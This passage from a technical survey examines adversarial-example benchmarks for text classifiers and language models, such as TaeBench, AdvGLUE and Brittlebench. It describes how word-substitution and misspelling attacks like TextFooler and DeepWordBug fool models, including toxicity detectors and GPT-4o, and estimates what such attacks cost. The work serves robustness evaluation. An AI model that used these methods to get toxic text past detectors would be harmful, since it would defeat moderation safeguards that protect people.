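Collecting five human labels per example is expensive for a large set. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) used models for most of the filtering in *TaeBench*, a collection of toxic messages altered so that a toxicity detector classifies them as harmless. They ran 25 attack recipes against three detectors. Twenty were variants of one attack, and the other five included DeepWordBug and TextFooler.

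After each filter, people judged a random sample of 200 examples:

| Filter | Examples left | Still toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Remove exact duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar checker | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness classifier | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Two toxicity models | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Almost half of the raw examples were duplicates, so adding variants of an attack can produce far fewer new examples than the raw count suggests. The grammar checker removed 50,000 examples without visibly improving quality, though samples of 200 are too small to show differences of a few points.

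The last filter kept an example only if two models both called it toxic. One was Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose language model that was right 76% of the time with the best prompt Zhu and colleagues found. The other was a toxicity classifier they had trained further on human labels.

This filter very probably removed more valid examples than mislabeled ones. Based on the sampled percentages, about 353,000 examples were toxic before filtering and 249,000 after. The filter removed about 137,000 examples in all, so roughly three quarters of those were still toxic and had valid labels, though sampling error makes that share uncertain. At least one of the filter's models had misclassified each of these valid examples, so they may include some of the hardest in the collection.

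Each stored example comes with its recipe, transformation, constraints and seed text, so users can undo some of these choices. Zhu and colleagues also ran the attacks on harmless messages to produce false alarms, which they added to a second version of the set.

### Balancing and splitting

A set that pools every successful attack will mostly reflect whichever tool produced the most successes. In *TCAB*, TextFooler succeeded in 94% of its attempts on SST-2, compared with 79% for DeepWordBug. But the collection has about 74,100 DeepWordBug examples from SST-2 and only 5,500 from TextFooler, because DeepWordBug made many more attempts. An overall score on those examples would mostly measure how well a model handles misspellings.

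Wang and colleagues wanted each attack to contribute a similar number of examples. For the distractions and human-written examples, which they didn't filter, they sampled as many from each source as the average filtered attack had supplied. But they didn't balance the filtered attacks themselves, so the MNLI test set has 402 misspelling examples from TextBugger and 69 examples from TextFooler.

Of the 4,978 test examples in AdvGLUE, 431 come from TextFooler and 933 from TextBugger. About 35% of the set consists of distractions or human-written examples. A low overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model is vulnerable to either attack, and evaluators should report results for each attack separately.

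The labels need balancing as well. In AdvGLUE's QQP test set, the correct answer is "not equivalent" for 297 of the 422 question pairs. A program that always gave that answer would have 70.4% accuracy, better than any of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested. They also report F1, which would be zero for this program at finding equivalent questions.

All versions of a seed text should go into the same part of the split. Otherwise, a model could be trained on one altered version of a review and tested on another. *TCAB* follows this rule, which matters there because the same text could be used in up to twelve attacks on each of three models. Reports should also give the number of seed texts, since 36 versions of one comment are much weaker evidence than 36 different comments.

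Wang and colleagues likewise split the seeds, putting 90% in the test set and 10% in a public development set. They keep the test set hidden and have researchers upload their models for scoring, which makes it harder to train on the answers.

### AdvGLUE scores in 2021

The table shows average scores for six pretrained models on GLUE, AdvGLUE, and three parts of AdvGLUE. ANLI consists of entailment examples that people wrote to fool models.

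| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | TextFooler part | TextBugger part | ANLI part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 16.6 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0 | 67.9 | 17.1 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 67.6 | 26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 74.9 | 22.8 |

Every model lost more than 30 points. The human-written entailment examples were much harder than the output of either attack.

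Wang and colleagues remark that BERT did worse than random guessing. The filtered examples are ones that another copy of BERT had already got wrong, so a model that fails in similar ways will score below chance.

ELECTRA's score is more informative because Wang and colleagues did not attack ELECTRA to build the set, yet it scored lower than RoBERTa, a type of model they did attack. They take this as evidence that the transfer filter found weaknesses common to different models, although choosing examples this way can still affect how models rank.

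The human accuracy figures, which average 85% to 92% across the tasks, are not a fair comparison because each annotator's answer is scored against the majority answer of a group of five that includes that annotator. The filter kept only examples on which at least four of the five agreed, so the expected score can't be below 80%.

### A fixed set or a fresh attack

Once the set exists, it can be used to test any model. The alternative is to rerun the attack on each new model. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*. They attacked a BERT sentiment classifier and saved the altered texts as a fixed set. They then trained two more BERT classifiers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

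| Accuracy under TextFooler | SST-2, fixed set | SST-2, fresh attack | IMDB, fixed set | IMDB, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked BERT | 5.7% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| First retrained BERT | 45.4% | 3.5% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| Second retrained BERT | 45.8% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 2.5% |

The retrained models are just as easy to fool as the original when they are attacked afresh. They look far more robust on the fixed sets because many of the stored examples depended on quirks of one training run, especially on the longer IMDB reviews. Attacks with PWWS gave the same pattern.

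A good score on a fixed set is therefore poor evidence that a model can withstand an attacker, who can look for new examples. Si and colleagues recommend measuring robustness with fresh attacks. Some researchers hadn't stated in their papers which method they used, so Si and colleagues had to email them to find out. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) reports results for both fixed sets and fresh attacks, which it calls "static" and "targeted". "Targeted" here means aimed at a particular model, not at a particular wrong label.

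Each run of a fresh attack produces new texts whose labels nobody has checked, and AdvGLUE's annotators rejected most of the examples they saw. An attack like TextFooler also needs confidence scores, which some services don't provide. Fresh attacks can also be slow. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 5,000 IMDB examples took up to 44 hours with TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler.

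A fixed set gives every model the same questions and needs checking only once, so it suits regression testing, which shows whether a new version still makes the old version's mistakes. To support claims about resistance to attack, a developer should run a fresh attack and have people label a sample of the results.

### Other uses of stored errors

Developers can add adversarial examples to a model's training data. Jin and colleagues generated examples from the training sets, retrained BERT with them, and attacked it again. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on movie reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Si and colleagues got a similarly small gain on SST-2, from 3.0% to 9.0%, although models trained this way did well on the fixed set.

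Stored examples also save other researchers from repeating the attacks. Yoo and colleagues released the output of four attacks on four models and four datasets, and Chiang and Lee used part of it to study whether the replacement words were synonyms.

Yoo and colleagues had built the collection to test detectors, programs that try to tell altered texts from ordinary ones. Other researchers train detectors on such examples. The baseline detectors in *TCAB* distinguished altered from unaltered texts with about 92% accuracy. Identifying the attack was harder, with accuracy of about 67%, compared with 8% for random guessing among the twelve options.

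A detector trained on known attacks may not recognise a new one. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) reports that a detector trained on the output of BAE, PWWS and TextFooler generalised well to other attacks, including DeepWordBug. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such detectors often struggle with unfamiliar attacks, and propose one that needs no adversarial examples for training. It uses an existing model trained to spot replaced words, hides the most suspicious words in a text, and treats a large change in the classifier's confidence as a sign of an attack.

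A detector's test set also needs unaltered texts, and Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to choose them. One takes them from different seed texts than the altered examples. The other uses every seed text from the attack run, including those the model got wrong before they were altered. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023) has a harder version of the test that also includes failed attacks, which brings it closer to real conditions.

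The same stored texts could test whether a method predicts a model's failures, but the answer key would have to change. For the 1,000 movie reviews in the worked count, the two keys would be:

| Text | Number | Should a detector flag it? | Should a failure predictor flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, BERT right | 860 | No | No |
| Original, BERT wrong | 140 | No | Yes |
| Altered, BERT fooled | 745 | Yes | Yes |
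| Altered, BERT still right | 115 | Yes | No |

A perfect detector of altered reviews would flag all 860 of them. If it were used to predict BERT's errors, it would raise 115 false alarms and miss all 140 errors on unaltered reviews.

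## Using the set on models other than the one attacked

An error set made from one model's failures is harder for that model than for other models, even if the others are no better. As an invented example, suppose sentiment classifiers A, B and C label the same 1,000 altered reviews. A and B each get 200 wrong, and C, which is weaker, gets 300 wrong. If the error set is the 200 reviews A got wrong, B gets 80 of them wrong and C gets only 50 wrong.

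| | Accuracy on all 1,000 reviews | Accuracy on A's 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 75% |

Models A and B are equally good overall, but on a set made from A's errors, A scores zero and B scores 60%. C is the worst of the three models, yet it scores highest on this set because its mistakes are the least like A's. If the set had been made from B's errors instead, A would have scored 60% and B zero.

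### How often the errors transfer

An adversarial example transfers if it also causes an error in a model that the attack never queried. Jin and colleagues collected TextFooler examples that had fooled one model and tested two other models on them. InferSent and ESIM are entailment models that predate BERT.

| Dataset | Attacked model | Accuracy of the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | LSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
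| IMDB | LSTM | CNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | CNN 84.1%, LSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

The CNN and the LSTM were 89% to 90% accurate on unaltered IMDB reviews, and the examples made against BERT lowered their accuracy by only about five points. On SNLI, the examples made against BERT lowered InferSent's accuracy by 26 points and ESIM's by 32.

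Jin and colleagues write that examples made against BERT, the more accurate model, transfer better, but their figures barely support this. Their results allow four comparisons, in which a model other than BERT is tested on examples made against BERT and on examples made against the remaining model. The examples made against BERT were clearly more damaging in only one comparison, where the model tested was ESIM.

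DeepWordBug's misspellings transferred much better. Gao and colleagues passed altered texts between four LSTMs, which read text in one direction or both and started with or without pretrained word vectors. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

The difference probably has several causes. All four LSTMs treated a misspelt word as "unknown", so they all lost the same information. A TextFooler synonym is usually a word the model knows, and its effect depends on what that model has learned about it. DeepWordBug also made all the edits it was allowed, while TextFooler stops once the attacked model gets the text wrong, so another model may still get it right. The four LSTMs were also more alike than the CNN, LSTM and BERT in the TextFooler experiment. The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from them which matters most.

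The gap between IMDB and SNLI is probably due more to text length. After the attack on BERT, an average IMDB review still had around 200 unchanged words for another model to use. SNLI sentences are much shorter, and a single word often decides the answer.

Wrong labels may also inflate the SNLI figures. Jin and colleagues' judges gave 15% of the altered pairs a different label, which could explain up to about half of the drop.

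Yuan, Zheng and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 63 classifiers, in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020). They attacked each model, took 500 successful examples and tried them on the others. The table shows how many of PWWS's examples on AG's News also fooled a second model. The BERT family includes RoBERTa and ALBERT.

| Attacked model | Also fooled an LSTM | Also fooled a CNN | Also fooled a BERT-family model |
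|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Even models of the same broad type shared fewer than half of their errors. Examples made against BERT-family models fooled LSTMs nearly twice as often as examples made against LSTMs fooled BERT-family models.

Yuan and colleagues varied one property at a time to find out which differences between models reduce transfer. They compared each result with the transfer between two copies of the tested model that differed only in their random starting values. With the PWWS attack on AG's News, changing how the model splits text (into words, word pieces or characters) lowered transfer by 28.6 points. Changing the type of network lowered it by 19.7 points, the word vectors by 8.5 and the number of layers by 6.6. The four changes ranked in the same order under a genetic attack,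 but none lowered transfer by more than five points.

Published transfer rates can measure different things. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes an attack designed for transfer, which uses a group of stand-in models to write several altered versions of each text. The paper counts the attack as a success if any version fools the target. If each of five versions had an independent 20% chance of fooling the target, the reported rate would be about 67%, but an error set with one version per text would fool it 20% of the time.

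### Selection and rankings

Partial transfer would do little harm to a comparison of models if it lowered every model's score by the same amount. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether the drop is equal across 18 pretrained models, from a small BERT-like model to large versions of DeBERTa.

Most of their experiments used AFLite, which takes an ordinary test set and removes the questions that are easy for one chosen model, without altering any text. The chosen model turns each text into a vector, and AFLite trains 64 simple classifiers on random subsets of the training vectors. It removes every test question that at least three quarters of the classifiers get right, then repeats this until few questions are left to remove.

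Phang and colleagues filtered two entailment datasets and two sets of commonsense questions with each of the 18 models in turn. They then tested all 18 on what remained.

Stronger filtering models left harder questions, and scores fell for all but a few of the weakest models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. After the strongest version of DeBERTa filtered it, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

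The rankings also changed depending on which model was used for filtering, especially on the entailment datasets. Part of this variation is probably noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking.

When Phang and colleagues tested each model on the set it had filtered, all but the weakest fell several places in the ranking and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this, because random reshuffling would have moved some of them up. The tested copy and the filtering copy had been trained separately for the task, so sharing a pretrained model was enough to cause the drop. An error set made against one RoBERTa classifier is therefore likely to be unfair to other classifiers built on RoBERTa.

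Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each entailment pair when the datasets were made. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MultiNLI set, but 73.2% on the pairs that remained after the strongest model's filtering. On SNLI it fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. Phang and colleagues think such pairs can still be useful, and suggest scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers instead of a single correct one.

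Phang and colleagues found similar signs in two sets that people had written to fool particular models, ANLI for entailment and AdversarialQA for reading comprehension. The people writing ANLI's second and third rounds had to fool RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. Only two of the 18 models had been targets for these sets, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from these results.

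None of these figures comes from TextFooler. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added it in a one-page workshop abstract with the same title. They report that TextFooler, AFLite and the human-written sets can all produce harder tests, and that the resulting rankings can be unstable. They give no separate numbers for TextFooler and don't seem to have published a fuller account of that experiment. They attribute the excess of disputed questions to AFLite alone.

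TextFooler examples very probably also penalize models related to the one attacked, because TextFooler generates each text to fool that model instead of choosing among existing texts. Si and colleagues' retrained BERT classifiers misclassified more than half of the stored SST-2 examples, although the attack had never queried those classifiers.

### The objection to adversarial test sets

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. Their basic requirement is that a clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task. A set of one model's errors fails this requirement because a new model can score well just by making different errors, as C did in the invented example. A developer could even do this on purpose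 by avoiding the attacked model's pretraining data.

Bowman and Dahl also object that such a set leaves out whatever the attacked model does well. If that model handles negation correctly, few negated sentences get into the set, so handling negation badly barely lowers a new model's score.

Bowman takes the argument further in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), arguing that anyone who makes mistakes, even a careful human annotator, would score 0% on a test made only of those mistakes. He concludes that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as measures of ability. This applies to claims that a model "understands only 40%" of an error set.

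Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) accept part of this in *Dynabench*, which describes a platform where people write examples to fool a model and other people check them. They answer that when a system does critical work, its worst-case performance matters more than its average. They recommend also testing on ordinary data and on all earlier rounds of adversarial data, so that a model can't gain by forgetting old skills. If a set depends too much on one attacked model, they would use several models with different designs and random seeds.

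Kiela and colleagues assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable stand-in for models that don't exist yet, but they admit that this isn't a complete answer. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) raises the related concern that large numbers of adversarial examples may give too much weight to rare events.

The two sides disagree more about fixed test sets than about attacks. Bowman and Dahl would accept "adversarial competitions", which compare how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. Dynabench uses a similar measure, how often people fool the current model. In his talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman also says the method seems promising for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. He objects to keeping the errors and using them as a general test.

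People still build benchmarks this way. *FLEX* (2025), which tests whether language models stay fair under misleading prompts, ran GPT-3.5 five times on each candidate prompt and dropped the prompt if GPT-3.5 gave a fair answer at least three times. Part of a newer model's lead over GPT-3.5 on the remaining 3,145 items therefore comes from this filtering.

### Correcting for difficulty

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023), propose a correction for sets that contain too many hard items. They estimate each item's difficulty from the errors of many earlier models, then split accuracy by difficulty level *h*:

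overall accuracy = Σₕ (share of items at level *h*) × (accuracy at level *h*)

Suppose a model gets 95% of easy reviews and 50% of hard ones right. If 80% of ordinary reviews are easy, its ordinary accuracy is 86%. On a set where half the reviews are hard, it scores 72.5%, but weighting its easy and hard accuracies by the original 80% and 20% shares gives 86% again.

Reweighting works only if the hard items in the set are a fair sample of the hard items in ordinary data. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues point out that specially constructed items don't meet this condition. TextFooler's texts are constructed this way, so reweighting can't recover a model's accuracy on ordinary reviews. Splitting scores by difficulty can still show whether one model leads only on the easy items.

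### Keeping only examples that fool several models

AdvGLUE's transfer filter discards the peculiarities of any one model, but it can make comparisons between families of models less fair.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack produces 1,000 altered reviews. Of three word-based classifiers trained on the same data, one misclassifies 200 of the reviews, and all three misclassify 60 of those 200. Two new classifiers, E and F, also misclassify 200 reviews each. E is another word-based model trained on the same data, while F reads text letter by letter and was trained on different reviews.

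| | All 1,000 reviews | One model's 200 errors | The 60 that fooled all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| F | 80% | 70% | 67% |

E and F are equally good, but the filter has widened the gap between their scores from 10 points to 42. E has most of the weaknesses its relatives share, and the filtered set contains little besides examples that exploit those weaknesses.

Yuan and colleagues attacked groups of models chosen because attacks on them transferred well to other models. They turned the results into word-replacement rules that anyone can apply without querying the target. The rules, which changed up to 30% of the words in a text, fooled the 63 models on 69.0% of AG's News texts on average, about as often as PWWS did with queries. The rate was only 33.0% for BERT-family models.

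One rule for negative film reviews replaces "toilet" with "bathroom". In the training data, "toilet" was associated with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones. Relying on this association is a fault in models trained on those reviews, and useful to know about. But a model trained on other data may not have learned the association, and would then look more robust without being better at judging reviews in general.

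Another rule changes "average" to "mediocre" in positive reviews, which can alter what the reviewer said. Filtering makes this problem worse because such examples tend to pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels. If the filter keeps 80 of those and 90 of the 900 valid ones, the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 47%.

Attacking models that differ more, particularly in how they split text into tokens, should reduce the set's bias towards one family. Yuan and colleagues found that examples made against a small group of models transferred better than those made against one, though the gains diminished beyond six models. A model unlike any in the group can still have weaknesses that the set misses.

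### Comparing models fairly

The simplest way to compare two models is to attack both and test each on the other's errors. If both error sets come from the same pool of altered texts, the order comes out right. Let A make *a* errors and C make *c*, with *s* in common. Then

A's accuracy on C's errors = 1 − *s*/*c*, and C's accuracy on A's errors = 1 − *s*/*a*

If two models are each scored on the other's errors, the one with fewer errors gets the higher score, as long as they share at least one error. In the first example, C scores 75% on A's errors and A scores 83% on C's, which correctly ranks A higher.

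TextFooler generates different texts for each model, so this proof doesn't strictly apply to it, but Jin and colleagues' results fit the pattern. In all six pairs of models, the one with higher accuracy on ordinary texts also did better on the other's adversarial examples. For example, BERT scored 90.2% on the CNN's IMDB examples, while the CNN scored 84.1% on BERT's.

Some further rules follow from the evidence:

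- Leave the attacked model out of the ranking, along with any model built on the same pretrained model, or report their scores separately.
- Test every model on the seed texts too, and count only the errors on texts whose original it got right.
- Train a second copy of the attacked model and test it on the set. If the copy scores 76%, as Si and colleagues' retrained BERT did on IMDB, another model's 80% is not much evidence of robustness.
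- Report a separate score for each attacked model's examples. If the order of the tested models changes from one group to the next, the set doesn't support a single ranking.
- Include ordinary texts, and altered texts that failed to fool the attacked model, so that the set also covers what that model does well.
- In a comparison based on fresh attacks, use the same seed texts and limits for every model, and count only the errors that people accept as valid. Suppose the attack fools one model on 80 of 100 seed texts and another on 60, but people accept only 30 of the first model's examples and 40 of the second's. The first model then has fewer valid errors, although the attack success rates suggest the opposite.

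## Applying the tools to current language models

A general language model such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 takes an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word.") followed by the text, and writes a reply. DeepWordBug and TextFooler need a classifier's confidence scores, so they need some adjustment to work on a general model.

### Getting scores and labels out of a written reply

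With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the attacker can compute a substitute for these scores. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT models, the researchers attacked three open chat models this way, using the probability that the model would write each candidate label after the prompt. The probabilities can be rescaled to add up to 1:

score(*y*) = *P*(*y* | instruction, text) / Σ *P*(*y′* | instruction, text)

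where the sum runs over all the allowed labels. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.54 and "negative" 0.06, with the rest spread over other words, the score for "positive" is 0.9.

Closed models may not return these probabilities. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) treated GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as services that return only an answer. An attacker can then ask the same question many times and use the share of "positive" replies as a score, which multiplies the number of queries. The attacker can also attack a stand-in model and hope that the inputs that fool it also fool the closed model.

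The reply may also fall outside the list of labels. Wang, Liang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Happy" when it has to choose among six emotions, including joy and love. In *DecodingTrust*, under the most detailed prompt, 2.6% of GPT-3.5's replies to unaltered texts and 9.8% of its replies to altered ones fell outside the list. Some of those replies described the sentence as jumbled or unclear, which may be accurate for a badly altered text. GPT-4 rarely refused, but sometimes called a review "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" were allowed.

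Counting every unparseable reply as an error can overstate the attack's success, because the model may only have failed to follow the answer format. It is better to report these replies separately and to set the parsing rules before the test. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators with access to the model's probabilities can skip parsing and take the choice with the highest probability.

### Separating the attack from chance

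A trained classifier normally gives the same text the same label every time. A general language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can label a borderline review positive on one run and negative on the next. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation, though hosted models can still vary a little.

Random variation in a model's answers is especially harmful during a search. Suppose a model labels a review correctly 98% of the time, regardless of which near-synonyms the review contains. An attack that tries up to 100 altered versions has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The attack stops at the first wrong answer and records a success, even though its changes had no effect.

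The remedy is to rerun the altered text and the seed text from each recorded success, say ten times each, and to keep the success only if the model usually fails on the altered text and usually succeeds on the seed text.

When testing a model on a whole set of texts, evaluators should measure how often its answers change on unaltered text before attributing any changes to the attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly. Asked again about the same 900 unaltered reviews, it gets 20 wrong, because some of its first answers were correct by chance. If it gets 75 of the altered versions wrong, only about 55 of those errors, or 6% of the 900, can be attributed to the alterations. IBM's *perturber* library (Tran, 2026) contains 68 text changes, including one that returns the text unaltered to serve as this control.

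Altering a text can also turn a model's wrong answer into a right one. Tran previews a test on science questions in which replacing words with easily confused ones changed about fifty answers per model, breaking some and correcting others, but left each model's accuracy almost the same. An attack starts only from texts that the model got right, so the resulting error set doesn't include any corrections. It is therefore worth also running altered versions of the texts it got wrong.

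Many published tests do not control for chance. Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to rewording. They ran each version of a question only once, so the second part also includes random variation, and they describe it as an upper bound on the effect of rewording.

### What an attack costs

TextFooler needed an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT. At that rate, 1,000 reviews take 1,134,000 calls.

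| Test on 1,000 texts | Calls |
|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, short film reviews | 33,000 |
| TextFooler, SNLI | 60,000 |
| TextFooler, short film reviews | 166,000 |
| TextFooler, AG's News | 357,000 |
| TextFooler, IMDB | 1,134,000 |
| TextFooler, IMDB, ten samples per query to estimate a score | 11,340,000 |
| Stored error set, each altered and seed text run five times | 10,000 |

The DeepWordBug figure comes from the attack on an LSTM, and the TextFooler figures from attacks on BERT. Attacking a model that is harder to fool will probably take more queries, because the attack runs for longer. On IMDB, Jin and colleagues needed only 524 queries per review against a CNN and 666 against an LSTM.

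An IMDB review with a short instruction is roughly 350 tokens, so the million-call attack would send about 400 million tokens, which would cost $800 at an assumed price of $2 per million. If the model also writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each answer, that adds about $3,400 at an assumed $10 per million. Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. The attack takes 13 days at one call per second, although an attacker can shorten this by working on many reviews at once.

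A sensible compromise is to attack short texts, or to run the attack on an open model, store the altered texts, and spend the budget for the closed model on running the stored set repeatedly. The stored set has the same selection problems as any set made against another model.

### Chat models on AdvGLUE in 2023

The earliest results come from small tests, because ChatGPT did not yet have an API. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the 13 February 2023 version on AdvGLUE's public development set, which has 148 film reviews and 78 question pairs. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the reviews and 18.0% of the question pairs wrong. It did better on every task than nine other models, including the related model text-davinci-003, which got 44.6% of the reviews wrong.

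These figures are plain error rates, although Wang, Hu and colleagues call them attack success rates. Their table lists random guessing at 50% for two labels and 66.7% for three. The figures therefore include texts that ChatGPT might have got wrong without any alteration, and with 148 reviews the margin of error is about eight points. Some of the labels are also doubtful. One altered review reads "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor", and ChatGPT called it negative, as many readers might, but its recorded label is positive.

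*DecodingTrust* followed in June 2023, testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the larger AdvGLUE test set and on matching unaltered texts. Because Wang, Xu and colleagues had made AdvGLUE by attacking BERT and RoBERTa models, *DecodingTrust* added a new set, AdvGLUE++, made by attacking Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three open chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack and two other word-level methods.

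| Average accuracy, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts | 79.1% | 87.6% |
| AdvGLUE | 67.4% | 78.2% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 59.7% | 63.3% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 50.4% | 59.0% |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 49.2% | 55.6% |

GPT-4 looked far more robust than the best system on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard, which scored 65.8%, but the comparison favored GPT-4 because most systems on the leaderboard were closely related to the models used to choose the examples. GPT-4 loses this advantage on AdvGLUE++, whose examples were made by attacking models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Alpaca was trained on GPT-3.5's output and Vicuna on conversations that people shared from ChatGPT, so both may have some of the same weaknesses as the GPT models.

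Wrong labels probably also explain part of the fall. GPT-4 was right on only 23% of the question pairs altered to fool Alpaca, though guessing would give about 50%. It was right on 92% of AdvGLUE's question pairs, whose labels annotators had checked. When a strong model scores far below chance on texts that weren't designed to fool it, wrong labels are a more likely cause than misreading. Shao and colleagues' annotators found many such labels in TextFooler's question pairs.

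Error rates for individual attacks should also be compared with the error rate on unaltered texts. GPT-4 got 9.4% of AdvGLUE's TextBugger examples and 24.9% of its TextFooler examples wrong, compared with about 12% of the unaltered texts. These figures give no sign that TextBugger's misspellings hurt GPT-4. However, the examples for each attack come from different texts, so a proper comparison would use only the original versions of the TextBugger examples.

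The wording of the instruction sometimes affected accuracy more than the attack did. A longer description of the question-matching task lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered pairs from 85.4% to 61.1%. With the original wording, its accuracy was only 3.4 points lower on altered pairs than on unaltered ones. Telling the models to ignore typos and odd synonyms barely changed GPT-4's average and lowered GPT-3.5's by about three points.

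*Robustness Over Time* (2023) also used AdvGLUE to compare releases of the same model. It distinguishes three parts of a query that an attacker can alter: the task description, the question, and any worked examples.

### Attacking the instruction

Altering the description is a different test from altering the text, because one bad instruction can spoil the answers to a whole dataset. *PromptRobust*, whose software is also known as PromptBench, applied DeepWordBug, TextFooler and five other methods to instructions in 2023 and left the texts alone. DeepWordBug, for example, turned an instruction's "Determine" into "Qetermine". The measure is the relative loss:

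performance drop rate = 1 − (score with altered instruction / score with original instruction)

TextFooler caused an average relative drop in accuracy of 31% across all models and 13 datasets, equivalent to a fall from 90% to 62%. DeepWordBug averaged 17%, TextBugger 21% and BERT-Attack 33%. The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, which matches neither of the two word-level averages in its results.

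The size of the drop differed greatly between models. Across all seven attacks, performance fell by 69% for Vicuna, 51% for Llama 2, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model from Google. Adding three worked examples to the instruction lowered the average drop from about 33% to 21%.

GPT-4's score fell by only 8%, but the researchers did not attack it directly. Finding one damaging instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset, or 87,200 calls for a dataset of 872 film reviews, which they considered too expensive with GPT-4. They instead gave it the instructions that had worked against ChatGPT. Those instructions transferred poorly to other models, with TextFooler's lowering the scores of UL2 and a smaller Google model by just 3% and 4%. GPT-4's 8% drop is therefore in line with what any model might lose to instructions aimed at a different model.

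Errors in an error set should be counted by instruction. A thousand wrong answers under one misspelt instruction count as a single finding, because a different wording may produce none of them.

### Word replacement against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Wang, Liang and colleagues designed their 2025 attack for models that return only an answer, which may be outside the list of labels. They ask the target model to label 50 texts, group the texts and answers into three clusters, and train a small stand-in classifier to predict a text's cluster. The attack then replaces words in a text with synonyms until the stand-in's prediction changes or the text drifts too far from the original, and sends the result to the target model.

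With a single query per text, the attack changed the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on an average of 45.5% of short messages labelled by emotion and 41.4% of film reviews rated on a five-point scale. With five candidates per text, both rates rose to about 69%.

Those rates use a looser definition of success than the 2023 results, so comparing the two can make the attacks look more effective than they are. An attack counts as successful if the answer differs from the model's earlier answer, so a change from "negative" to "very negative" counts. Chance also raises the rates, particularly with five tries. If a model changes its answer on 5% of repeated questions, five tries would produce at least one change 23% of the time without any attack. A fair test would give the unaltered text the same number of tries.

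### Typing errors in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

The broadest recent evidence comes from Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues first released in March 2026 and revised that October. Brittlebench used no attack search and tested every model with the same kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes were typos, extra spaces, split or merged words and deleted stop words. Padding added quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt.

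| Largest drop in accuracy, in points | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
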